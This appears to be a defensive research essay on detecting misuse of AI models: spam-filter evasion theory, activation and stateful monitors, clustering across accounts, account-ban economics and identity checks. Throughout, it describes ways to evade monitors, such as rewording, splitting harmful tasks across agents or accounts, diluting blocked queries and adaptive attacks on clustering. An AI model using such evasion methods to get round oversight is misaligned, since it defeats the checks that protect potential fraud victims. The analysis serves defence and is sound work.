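| Allows for the spammer | Replacing words with synonyms | 164 | 1 |
| Allows for the spammer | Adding words | 93 | 0 |

The improved filter calculates the probability that a spammer produced a given email by altering another one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without blocking more legitimate mail. But the game assumes that the spammer knows every weight in the original filter, that the operator knows how much each change burdens the spammer, and that the spammer doesn't expect the operator to respond.

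Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows the filter perfectly, and asked how many queries he would need without that knowledge. Their spammer doesn't know the filter's weights, but he starts with one message that it blocks and one that it allows, and he can submit any others he likes. He wants a message that passes and stays as close as possible to his ideal sales pitch, since each departure from that pitch makes it less useful to him. He doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter to find one.

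Linear filters are provably vulnerable to this kind of search. When a filter uses continuous quantities, the spammer can find a passing message whose changes are as close as he likes to the minimum needed. The number of queries grows only *polynomially*, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. When the filter records only whether each word is present, even working out whether a particular word matters can be extremely hard. The spammer can still find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again in a polynomial number of queries. If he tried every combination of words instead, the number of queries would double with each extra word.

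Lowd and Meek tested the second result on filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on how many words the spammer could choose from. The median number of words changed ranged from 10 to 34, and over half the searches came within 17% of the minimum. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the search could not start because it found no word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and expected that a spammer who knew the field could use far fewer queries.

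Modern classifiers violate several of these assumptions, often to the defender's advantage. In a linear filter, a word adds the same amount to the score whatever else the message contains, so what a sender learns from one message applies to all the others. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on its context, so a change that matters in one email may make no difference in the next. No comparable theorem limits the number of queries a sender needs against such a filter. Such guarantees can fail even for simple rules, as in Lowd and Meek's example of a filter that allows only two exact messages. A sender who knows the less useful one can find the other only by luck or by an enormous search.

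The theory also assumes that the filter's answers are exact and that the sender knows which features it uses and how much each change weakens his message. He usually doesn't know how much persuasiveness a change loses, because he can measure that only by testing on people. Lowd and Meek left open how well the search would work if the answers were noisy or the filter were retrained often.

Other factors favour the sender. The spammer of 2005 altered single words, while a language model can fluently rewrite a whole email. The sender can also stop at the first passing message that is good enough, well before finding the best one. An efficient search may still defeat a filter even if nobody has proved that such a search exists, as happened with Beam's defences.

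### What the best single-item monitors catch

Filters have improved greatly since then. A *text monitor* is a second AI model that reads the first model's inputs and outputs. An *activation monitor* reads the first model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Alfano and colleagues built an activation monitor for hacking requests and trained it on more than a million labelled conversation segments, each containing a single request, action or explanation.

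They compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that they used as a text monitor. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of the harmless conversations in a validation set.

| What the monitor had to catch | Threshold | Activation monitor | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful segments | 5% | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful segments | 1% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Conversations containing harm | 5% | 94.1% | 92.6% |
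| Conversations containing harm | 1% | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5% threshold, the activation monitor was much better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a conversation but hardly better at detecting whether a conversation contained any. The comparison partly favours the monitor, because it was trained on labels from the same process that produced the test's correct answers, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. The monitor also flagged more of the segments labelled harmless (10.8% against 7.2%), although some of those looked harmful on inspection.

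A request for a phishing email is usually short and stands alone, unlike the long sessions in this test. On isolated hacking requests, the text monitors did slightly better than the activation monitor at low false-alarm rates. Results for hacking may not carry over to fraud, since a fraudulent email can be identical to an honest one.

The great advantage of activation monitors is that they need little computation. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple ones add almost no computation and perform about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. A provider can therefore run one on all its traffic and send only the suspicious cases to a check that needs more computation. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind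 have deployed systems that work this way.

Alfano and colleagues' monitor retains earlier parts of a conversation but nothing from other conversations, so a user who starts a new conversation after each failure faces a static filter. The researchers replayed successful attacks on Beam to see how many the monitor would have caught. It would have reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful goals (18%), at least one attack would still have succeeded. The attacker had received no feedback from the monitor, so these figures don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who adapted to its responses.

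### How false positives limit strictness

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that a company can realistically stop or review only a small fraction of its harmless traffic. The paper therefore treats the catch rate at a fixed false positive rate as a key measure of a monitor.

The limit is tight because misuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At its 5% threshold, the activation monitor would catch about 940 of them and flag about 50,000 harmless ones, or 53 for each harmful one caught. The 1% threshold would reduce that ratio to about 12 to one, but the monitor would then miss 20% of harmful conversations instead of 6%. If tries were independent, a persistent user would have an even chance of success after about three tries instead of eleven, and an automated search could easily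 make either number of tries.

The actual false positive rate also depends on the traffic. At the 5% threshold, Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions but 6.9% of the harmless conversations in a set from real deployments.

Designers of spam filters also had to choose between blocking more legitimate email and missing more spam. When Dalvi and colleagues raised the penalty for blocking a legitimate email from 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing a spam email, the number of spam emails the ordinary filter missed rose from 94 to 165, before the spammer had altered any messages.

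Some attacks can succeed even when the filter judges every message correctly. Pramod and colleagues describe users who split a harmful goal into parts that are each harmless. A stricter threshold would mostly block honest people who make the same requests. To catch someone splitting up a harmful goal, a filter needs some record of the earlier parts.

### Passing the filter and persuading the reader

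Because a harmful message has to get past the filter and then persuade a reader, for each variant:

sender's return = chance of passing × chance of persuading

Rewording a message to get it past the filter produces more victims only if it raises the pass rate by a larger factor than it lowers the share of recipients persuaded. For example, if an email passes 20% of the time and persuades 10% of those who receive it, a thousand copies produce 20 victims. If the filter reacts to certain phrases, the sender might reword the email so that it passes 80% of the time and still persuades 9% of recipients, which would raise the total to 72.

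Now suppose the filter reacts to the request for a password. Without the request, the email would again pass 80% of the time, but perhaps only 1% of recipients would give anything away. That makes 8 victims, so the sender does better to leave the request in, even though the filter will block most copies. He may know exactly what the filter looks for and still gain nothing by avoiding it.

A sender can reword a message with little effort. In the phishing experiment at the German university, generic emails drew about the same share of clicks whether a person or an AI model had written them. If a filter forces the sender to change the substance of the scam, he may also have to test the new version on people.

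*Adversarial classification* (2018) describes a similar effect in payment fraud. Fraudsters who learn that large transactions attract attention may switch to smaller, more frequent ones. They avoid detection but earn less from each transaction, so they need more transactions.

Attacks on AI models can also lose their value in the process of getting past a safeguard. Nguyen and colleagues tested one type of attack that appeared to succeed in 96% of cases when they checked the answers only for refusals. When a judge also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing, the success rate fell to 2.7%. Of 50 answers from one model, 31 merely restated the request.

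Filters that target a message's substance also have drawbacks. Real banks ask customers to log in, and real suppliers send new payment details, so a filter that blocked all such messages would block a lot of legitimate mail. A fraudster may also find another way to get the same money, in which case the loss of persuasiveness is only temporary.

### What a static filter is good for

Most of these weaknesses matter only against someone who keeps trying. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a scam. If refused, 900 of them give up after one try, while the other 100 make up to a hundred independent tries each. A filter that misses 1% of tries would let through about 9 people from the first group and 63 from the second. It would stop 93% of people overall but fail against most of those who persist. The real percentage depends on how many people keep trying.

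The filter makes determined users try more times before they succeed. If tries are independent and the filter misses each one with probability p, a user needs 1/p tries on average, so cutting the miss rate from 20% to 1% raises the average from 5 to 100. That difference hardly matters when each try takes almost no money or effort, but it matters more when failed tries use up accounts or leave a trail that a stateful monitor can follow.

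A good static filter makes other defences more effective. With no filter, a fraudster succeeds at the first try and leaves no failures to count. Suppose a provider closes an account after ten tries. If the filter misses 20% of tries, 89% of persistent users will get a message through before they lose the account. If it misses 1%, about 10% will.

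## Detecting the search instead of the message

To close an account after ten tries, an operator needs a stateful monitor, which tracks queries over time and can recognize that the ten are related. Someone who rewords one scam forty times leaves forty closely related queries, many of them blocked, even if none looks harmful on its own.

When someone splits a harmful goal into harmless parts, filters block few of the queries, but the queries are still related to one another. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at every step, from cover letters to interview questions.

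### From images to text

The idea of watching for a search comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker might take a picture of a dog and keep changing it slightly until the classifier labels it as something else. Attackers who can't look inside the classifier have to learn from its answers, which usually takes thousands of queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed looking for this series of queries instead of judging each picture alone.

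Their detector stores each user's queries for a limited time. A neural network turns every picture into a short list of numbers, with similar numbers for pictures that look alike. When a new picture arrives, the detector calculates its average distance from the most similar earlier ones and flags it if that distance is below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. A flag leads to a ban, possibly after a random delay that hides which query caused it.

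An attacker with several accounts can evade this detector because it compares only queries from the same user. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each new picture with recent ones from all accounts. It reduces each picture to a set of one-way hashes, codes that are easy to calculate from the picture but practically impossible to reverse. Nearly identical pictures share most of their codes. Blacklight detected most types of attack within two to six queries, and when it rejected every query it had flagged, no attack succeeded. Against the earlier detector, which clears its memory after each alarm, persistent attackers succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

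Both detectors rely on the altered picture staying close to the original, but text has no such firm limit. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that attackers can reword their queries freely, so a detector has to compare meanings. Honest users of language models also send similar requests. Thousands may ask for a polite payment reminder on the same afternoon, so after finding a group of similar queries, the monitor still has to determine whether the group is harmful.

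Scammers can change a message only so much, because a phishing email that drops the request for a password loses most of its value. Variants of one scam therefore tend to share a purpose even when they share few words.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes such a defence as typically having a classifier, a similarity measure, a store of past queries and a threshold. If the operator lowers the similarity needed for a match, the defence catches better-disguised variants but also flags more harmless queries.

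Besides similarity, a detector can check whether each query depends on the answers to earlier ones. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, note that successive frames from a security camera look as much alike as an attacker's pictures. But only the attacker chooses each picture based on earlier answers. The researchers added a test for this dependence and reported a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another leading detector. Nobody has yet shown that the test works as well on text.

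No stateful monitor can detect a search that takes place elsewhere. If an attacker practises on a similar classifier of his own, the real one receives only the finished picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner say their method can't detect such attacks. Nor can a monitor detect the search when a fraudster perfects an email on his own computer.

### Counting blocks on one account

The simplest stateful monitor ignores what the queries are about and counts how many the filter blocks. Suppose the filter blocks 1% of an ordinary user's queries and 50% of a searcher's. Every account starts with a score of 1, and the monitor updates the score after each query:

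- after a block, it multiplies the score by 0.50 / 0.01 = 50
- after a pass, it multiplies the score by 0.50 / 0.99 ≈ 0.505

The score measures how much better the account's record fits a searcher than an ordinary user. The monitor flags the account when the score reaches a million. Statisticians call this kind of rule a sequential probability ratio test. The score stays at 1 on average among ordinary users, so at most one in a million of them will ever be flagged, however long they use the service.

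The average number of queries needed to detect a searcher is roughly:

queries needed ≈ ln(1/α) / kl(s, u)

Here α is the false alarm rate, s is the share of the searcher's queries that the filter blocks, and u is the share for an ordinary user. As in the Lai-Robbins bound, kl measures the evidence per trial. With s at 50% and u at 1%, each query provides 1.61 units of evidence on average. A false alarm rate of one in a million requires 13.8 units, so about nine queries are enough.

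| Share of the searcher's queries blocked | Queries needed, one false alarm per 1,000 users | Queries needed, one false alarm per million users |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 4 | About 9 |
| 10% | About 50 | About 100 |
| 5% | About 170 | About 330 |
| 2% | About 1,800 | About 3,500 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the number of queries needed to detect a searcher. But that number rises steeply as the searcher's block rate approaches an ordinary user's. If the searcher's block rate is 2%, a single query provides almost no evidence about who sent it.

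A searcher could lower his block rate by also sending harmless queries. To lower it from 50% to 2%, he would have to send about 48 harmless queries for every real try. The monitor would then need about 3,500 queries to detect him, but only about 70 of those would be real tries. He would get eight times as many real tries as he would without the harmless queries, but he would have to send 400 times as many queries. He would not need to do this against a filter that fails after five tries.

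The false alarm rate of one in a million depends on assumptions that real users often violate, including that blocks are independent. An honest user whose request is wrongly blocked may well send it again, and four blocks in a row on a new account would raise the score to 6.25 million.

Another assumption is that the filter blocks 1% of every honest user's queries. If it blocks 10% of the queries from a novelist who writes about fraudsters, the novelist has up to a 7.5% chance of eventually reaching the threshold. Anyone with a block rate above about 15% is practically certain to reach it eventually. An operator would therefore do better to set the threshold using real users' records than from the formula alone.

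### Why most flags can be wrong

As with single messages, the rarity of misuse means that even an accurate monitor may flag mostly honest people. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers. The monitor detects 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 attackers and about 1,000 honest users:

share of flags that are correct = 90 / (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

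If the provider closed every flagged account, it would ban eleven honest users for each attacker.

A false positive rate also means little unless we know whether it applies to each item or each user. The 0.1% in Chen, Carlini and Wagner's experiment applied to each picture, so if false flags fell at random, someone who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of being flagged falsely at least once. The researchers acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate.

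The provider can wait for more evidence before flagging an account. If the block-counting test really produced only one false alarm per million users and the monitor still detected 90 of the attackers, about 99% of the flags in this example would be correct. The provider can also run a second check on flagged accounts. If that check confirms 90% of the flagged attackers and only 1% of the flagged honest users, 81 attackers and 10 honest users remain, so 89% of the remaining flags are correct. The second check can be slow and thorough because it covers about 1,100 accounts instead of a million.

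### Comparing conversations across accounts

A searcher with several accounts can abandon each one before its score reaches the threshold. An account with two blocks and two passes has a score of about 640, which is far below the threshold and looks unremarkable on its own. But if the operator knows that the accounts belong to the same person, it can multiply their scores. Two such accounts give a product of about 400,000, and a third raises it to about 260 million.

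Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that links conversations by their content, whichever account they come from. For each new request, it works as follows:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model turns the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
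3. The system compares the embedding with the average embedding of each existing cluster, a group of similar conversations. If one is close enough, the conversation joins that cluster. Otherwise, it starts a new one.
4. The cluster stores its suspicious conversations, removes duplicates and adds up the highest scores.
5. If the new request is suspicious by itself, or the cluster's total is high enough, a language model reads the request together with the most suspicious conversations in the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

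Suppose the ordinary monitor flags conversations that score above 0.5, and a cluster of conversations is reviewed if its five highest scores total at least 2. Five conversations that each score 0.45 would all pass the ordinary monitor, but their total of 2.25 would trigger a review.

Comparing each new request with every earlier conversation would take too long on a busy service, so the system compares it with the clusters, which are far fewer. The language model in the last step is slower, but it handles only a small share of requests. It is instructed to give more weight to harmful steps repeated across different sessions than to repetition within one session.

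### How well the monitor worked

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an attack that splits a hacking task among several AI agents. A supervising model gives each agent a narrow job that looks like ordinary engineering, and only the supervisor has access to the task's purpose. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught this attack about 20% of the time but nearly always caught an attack that split the task within a single conversation.

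The researchers then mixed 50 attack tasks into harmless conversations with coding and web agents. The harmless conversations outnumbered the harmful ones ten to one in some runs and a hundred to one in others. The researchers counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and they defined the false positive rate as the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused anything.

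| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison, with a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the researchers' measure of detection time fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. About 99% of requests never reached the slower language model, so their extra delay was negligible.

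Brown and colleagues say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the false positive rates differ between the two settings, but it does show that false alarms remain a serious problem. In a run with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 1.47% means a refusal in about 400 harmless conversations. Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of attacks, which would raise the ratio of false alarms to attacks.

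Early detection matters because some harm can't be undone. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups by checking whether the first alarm came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had achieved the attacker's goal. In one of their examples, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email and passes on the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would count as a success in many tests but would come too late to protect anyone. All the monitors' alarms were poorly timed when the attacker had split the task into parts.

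Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of their monitor for two months. The testers could see the suspicion scores and clusters, and they produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across neighbouring clusters and delay the review. The researchers then made the system compare each request with several related clusters. Ambiguous conversations had also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and gives priority to the most suspicious material.

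In the exercise, the monitor unexpectedly also caught ordinary jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, because the testers reused variants of the same attack under different user IDs. The chance of a flag rose as related activity built up across sessions, but soon leveled off as a single conversation got longer. This is encouraging for detecting message testing, which also produces many variants of one idea. However, the experiment involved hacking, and fraudulent emails are harder to tell from honest ones.

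In November 2026, Sabolić and colleagues reported that clustering cut the success rate of standard iterative attacks from about 80% to between 0% and 9%. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded up to 100% of the time. The defender had only the text of the queries and no account information, and they note that defences which link queries in other ways may have different weaknesses.

### Evidence that is harder to change than wording

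Replacing a payment card, a phone number or a bank account takes more work than rewording an email, and each of them may connect accounts whose messages look unrelated. The evidence is spread among several companies:

| Who holds it | Evidence that could connect accounts |
|---|---|
| AI provider | Payment details, phone numbers, network addresses, times of use |
| Mail service | Sending servers, links, recipients' reports |
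| Advertising platform | Who pays for the adverts, the websites they lead to, users' reports |
| Bank | The account that receives the victims' money |

None of this evidence is conclusive. A family may share a card, and an office may share a network address. If the operator pools the scores of everyone at that address, one searcher can get all his colleagues flagged. Determined attackers also plan for such links. Li and colleagues assumed that their attacker would have many accounts and network addresses and would switch to new ones after a ban. How much this protects the attacker depends on how much a new account costs.

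The fraudster can't prevent victims' reports by rewording the message. If his search succeeds, he sends more copies of the winning variant, and it fools more of the people who receive it. Both effects should increase complaints about that variant. But the complaints come after people have received the message, and often after they have lost money. Many victims never complain.

Evidence from outside an AI provider can help it detect misuse, as a case from Cambodia shows. According to *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, WhatsApp gave OpenAI its first lead on a network that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams. The scammers' stories and false identities varied, but OpenAI found the same pattern of fraud throughout. It banned a group of coordinated accounts and shared information with other companies. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped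 an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI blocked new registrations. The total losses are unknown, but some scammers mentioned in their chats that victims had lost thousands of dollars.

### Campaigns that providers have caught

Other reports from 2026 confirm that providers can connect large numbers of accounts. The biggest cases involve *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy software developer could easily exceed, so the volume was extraordinary only when the accounts were counted together.

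In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' internal reasoning, which the company normally withholds from users. The earliest activity OpenAI found dated from the first week of July. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that the campaign used more than 15,000 accounts.

These campaigns weren't meant to persuade anyone, but they posed the same problem for the provider because the activity was spread across many accounts, each with a small part of it. They also show that a well-funded organisation can obtain thousands of accounts. To catch this activity, a monitor that examines each account alone would have to flag behaviour that is common among honest customers.

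Propaganda operations have been smaller and more varied. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts that the company banned. Both probably originated in China, and one produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported on a Russian operation and an Iranian one. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) explains that the Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for and seem to have written much of its published material themselves. A monitor that looked only for AI-written propaganda would have missed that material.

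Human investigators may also find connections that an automated monitor misses. Brown and colleagues cite a hacking campaign against about thirty targets, in which the attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

These public reports are evidence that providers can detect coordination, which a search across many accounts would also require. We can't use them to estimate what share of campaigns providers catch, because nobody has a list of the ones that escaped. They also don't show that any of the operators used a bandit algorithm.

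### Honest senders who also test

An honest marketer may ask a language model for a hundred versions of one advert, then come back the next day for variations on the five that did best. A monitor that measures only similarity would score this much like a fraudster's search.

False alarms among such users could outnumber all the correct flags. Suppose that 20,000 of the provider's million accounts belong to marketers who test messages, and that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of them and 0.1% of other honest users. The marketers would add about 1,000 false flags to the roughly 1,000 from everyone else, and the share of flags that are correct would fall from 8% to about 4%.

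Blocks help to separate the two groups. A shoe company can test hundreds of slogans without any being blocked, whereas someone searching for a filter's limits will usually have many messages blocked. The distinction is less clear for sellers of loans, weight-loss products or cryptocurrency, whose honest adverts resemble common scams. Filters probably block more of their messages, and their staff will naturally reword a rejected advert and try again.

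The order of events might help in these cases, as it did with the security camera. A marketer mostly changes a message because of how customers respond, while a person testing a filter changes it because it was blocked. An AI provider usually can't see customers' responses, but it can check whether new versions tend to follow blocks. A monitor for this pattern would still flag some honest advertisers, and the provider would have to measure its accuracy on real marketing accounts.

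Security trainers are even harder to distinguish from fraudsters, because a company that prepares exercises like the one at UC San Diego Health needs many versions of realistic phishing emails. A provider could reduce false alarms by letting these customers register and prove who they are. Fraudsters would then have a reason to pose as trainers or take over registered accounts, so the provider would still need to monitor those accounts.

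The consequences of a flag should depend on how reliable it is. A delayed reply or a request for more information does limited damage to an honest business, but a ban in the middle of a campaign may cost it a lot of money. In their instructions to their language model, Brown and colleagues warn that the test's strict policy may block legitimate security work and that false positives can cause harm.

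### What linking accounts means for privacy

Counting blocked queries requires very little personal information. The sequential test needs only one number for each account, and the operator can delete the text of a query as soon as the filter has classified it, so the test can run for months without keeping old conversations.

Comparing what people write is more intrusive. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warned that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, and kept compact encodings instead of whole pictures. Blacklight's one-way hashes reveal even less. But they work best for near-copies, and a fraudster can easily reword a text. To recognise a reworded scam, a monitor needs a record of its meaning, which also contains some of what the user wanted to keep private.

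Brown and colleagues' monitor goes further, because its language model processes excerpts from other people's conversations before classifying the current one. Most of those people may be honest users who happened to ask about something similar. Storing only excerpts from suspicious conversations affects fewer people, but if the system raises many false alarms, a large share of the stored material will still come from innocent users.

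A short retention period limits the intrusion but helps patient attackers. Li and colleagues suggest clearing the stored fingerprints every day or two. That is long enough to catch an automated search that sends thousands of queries in an afternoon, but a person who tries one new wording a week would never have two queries in the store at once. To catch the slowest searches, the operator would have to keep more data about everyone.

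The lead from WhatsApp helped OpenAI find scammers it might otherwise have missed. But when companies share leads and one is wrong, an innocent person could lose access to several services at once without knowing which company made the original mistake. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing specific evidence, such as a fraudulent web address, instead of only a list of suspects, so that the company receiving it can check it against its own records before closing anyone's account.

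## Rate limits, bans and the price of an account

An operator that detects a search still has to stop it. It can limit how many queries an account may send each day, or it can ban the account. Both measures act on accounts, and a searcher may have many of them:

query budget = number of accounts × daily limit per account × number of days

With a limit of 100 queries a day, one account can send 3,000 queries in a month, and a thousand accounts can send three million. If accounts cost $0.30 each, the searcher can buy a thousand for about $300. A limit on each account therefore restricts the total only when accounts are scarce.

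The companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude had plenty of accounts. TryHackMe's *Anthropic reports data harvesting activity linked to Claude* describes one proxy network, a service that resells access to AI models, that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. With a limit of ten queries a day per account, that network could still have sent 200,000 a day, enough to complete all 16 million exchanges in the alleged copying in 80 days. The same limit would have made Claude nearly useless to honest customers. Bans didn't stop the traffic either. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* quotes Anthropic as saying that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place."

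Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that nobody can say whether a defence works without first stating the attacker's query budget. They say this budget depends on the attacker's money, the provider's quotas, rate limits and monitoring, and how well the attacker evades them. They treat everything the attacker does on his own computer as free. For a fraudster, that includes writing the message variants and choosing which to submit.

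### What a first success costs

The price of accounts can be combined with the strength of the filter in one formula. Let p be the chance that a query succeeds, c the price of a query, a the price of an account, and b the chance that a failed query ends in a ban. If the tries are independent, the searcher needs 1/p queries on average, and (1 − p)/p of them fail. The queries cost c/p. Each failure costs him an account with probability b, so replacing banned accounts costs a × b × (1 − p)/p. Adding the price of the first account gives:

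expected cost of a first success = a + c/p + a × b × (1 − p)/p

Suppose one query in a thousand succeeds, a query costs $0.01, and one failure in ten ends in a ban. For one success, the searcher spends about $10 on queries and loses about 100 accounts. The total is about $40 if an account costs $0.30 and about $2,010 if it costs $20.

| Chance that a query succeeds | Expected cost, accounts at $0.30 | Expected cost, accounts at $20 |
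|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.67 | $38 |
| 1% | $4.30 | $219 |
| 0.1% | $40 | $2,030 |
| 0.01% | $400 | $20,100 |

A strong filter and expensive accounts reinforce each other. If the filter lets through one query in ten, even a $20 account price adds little protection, because the searcher usually succeeds before losing more than one account. Bans cost him more than queries do whenever a × b is greater than c, which in this example is any account price above $0.10.

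The formula assumes that a banned searcher loses his account but not what he has learned. This is realistic, since he keeps his own records and a static filter gives his next account the same answers. The assumption matters most when each query builds on the last. If he has to learn from 30 failed queries before he finds a way through, and b is 10%, he uses four accounts on average. If every ban erased his progress, he would use about 24.

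If each failure carries a 10% chance of a ban and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of an honest user's queries, someone who sends 30 a day would lose an account about once a month. The provider therefore needs b to be high for searchers and close to zero for everyone else, which only a stateful monitor can achieve. The block-counting test described earlier would flag a new account after four blocks in a row, so b is about 25% for a searcher whose queries nearly all fail, and the $2,030 becomes roughly $5,000.

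### What accounts sell for

Most online platforms ask new users to enter a code sent by text message. Sellers with thousands of SIM cards will receive that code for anyone who pays. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these sellers' daily prices for more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the *Science* paper behind the index, covers 197 countries.

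The table applies the formula to the index's average prices for the year to July 2025, with p, c and b unchanged.

| Country of the phone number | Average price of a verification | Expected cost of a first success |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $18 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $20 |
| United States | $0.26 | $36 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $337 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $507 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. But a buyer can usually choose the cheapest country. A Facebook account registered with a Russian number can post about an American election, and few readers will notice. WhatsApp and Telegram, however, show a user's phone number to other users, so an operation aimed at one country needs numbers from that country. A verification costs $1.02 on average for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared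 with $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X. In the month before national elections, prices rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

The Jerusalem Post quotes Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, as calling the costs "absolutely trivial". The listed price slightly understates them because some verifications fail. When the team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A buyer who pays $0.10 for every attempt, including failures, would spend about $0.48 per working account with the first seller and $0.11 with the second. Much of the difference arises because platforms have learned to recognise cheap virtual numbers, while a physical SIM card looks like any customer's.

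These prices cover only the text message. The searcher may also need an email address, a network address that looks ordinary, and a payment card if the provider serves only paying customers. An account with a good history costs more. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* found a shop selling "high trust" accounts for Google's advertising system for £5 to £300, so the $20 in the example is a plausible price for an account that a platform already trusts.

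Governments can also raise the price. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used in this trade. By September 2025, after Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of others, sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers but still sold numbers from other countries. A national law can make that country's numbers scarce, which helps most on services that require a local number.

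### Identity checks at AI providers

A provider can also ask for identification that is harder to buy than a phone number. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company is introducing checks for "a few use cases". The user needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that a spokesman described the checks as a way for a small group of flagged users to appeal instead of losing their accounts outright.

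It is sensible to require an identity check when an account sets off the monitor. Most honest users never see the check, and a searcher has to produce a new face and a new document each time they trigger it.

OpenAI has rationed identities more directly. Singh (2025) reports on a scheme to verify organisations before they can use some of its advanced models. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a searcher who loses 100 accounts before his first success would need about 25 years with a single ID, or 25 people willing to lend theirs for a year. He can shorten this by paying more people for the use of their IDs, but he has to recruit them, and any of them could reveal what he is doing.

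The strictest account checks control access to models' hacking capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a programme in which users who pass stronger verification get more capable models with fewer restrictions. Anthropic had given its comparable model to only about 40 organisations. By late 2026, OpenAI required individuals in the programme to have a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that applicants go through a government ID check and bank-style customer screening. The security key makes accounts harder to trade because the seller has to post the device to one buyer instead of emailing a password to many.

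Verification is harder to require for persuasive writing than for help attacking a network, because few customers need the latter and almost all of them want help with an email. A provider could still require it for unusual volume, such as thousands of versions of one message in a day. An honest agency would probably accept that, but a fraudster who needs only forty versions would never reach the threshold.

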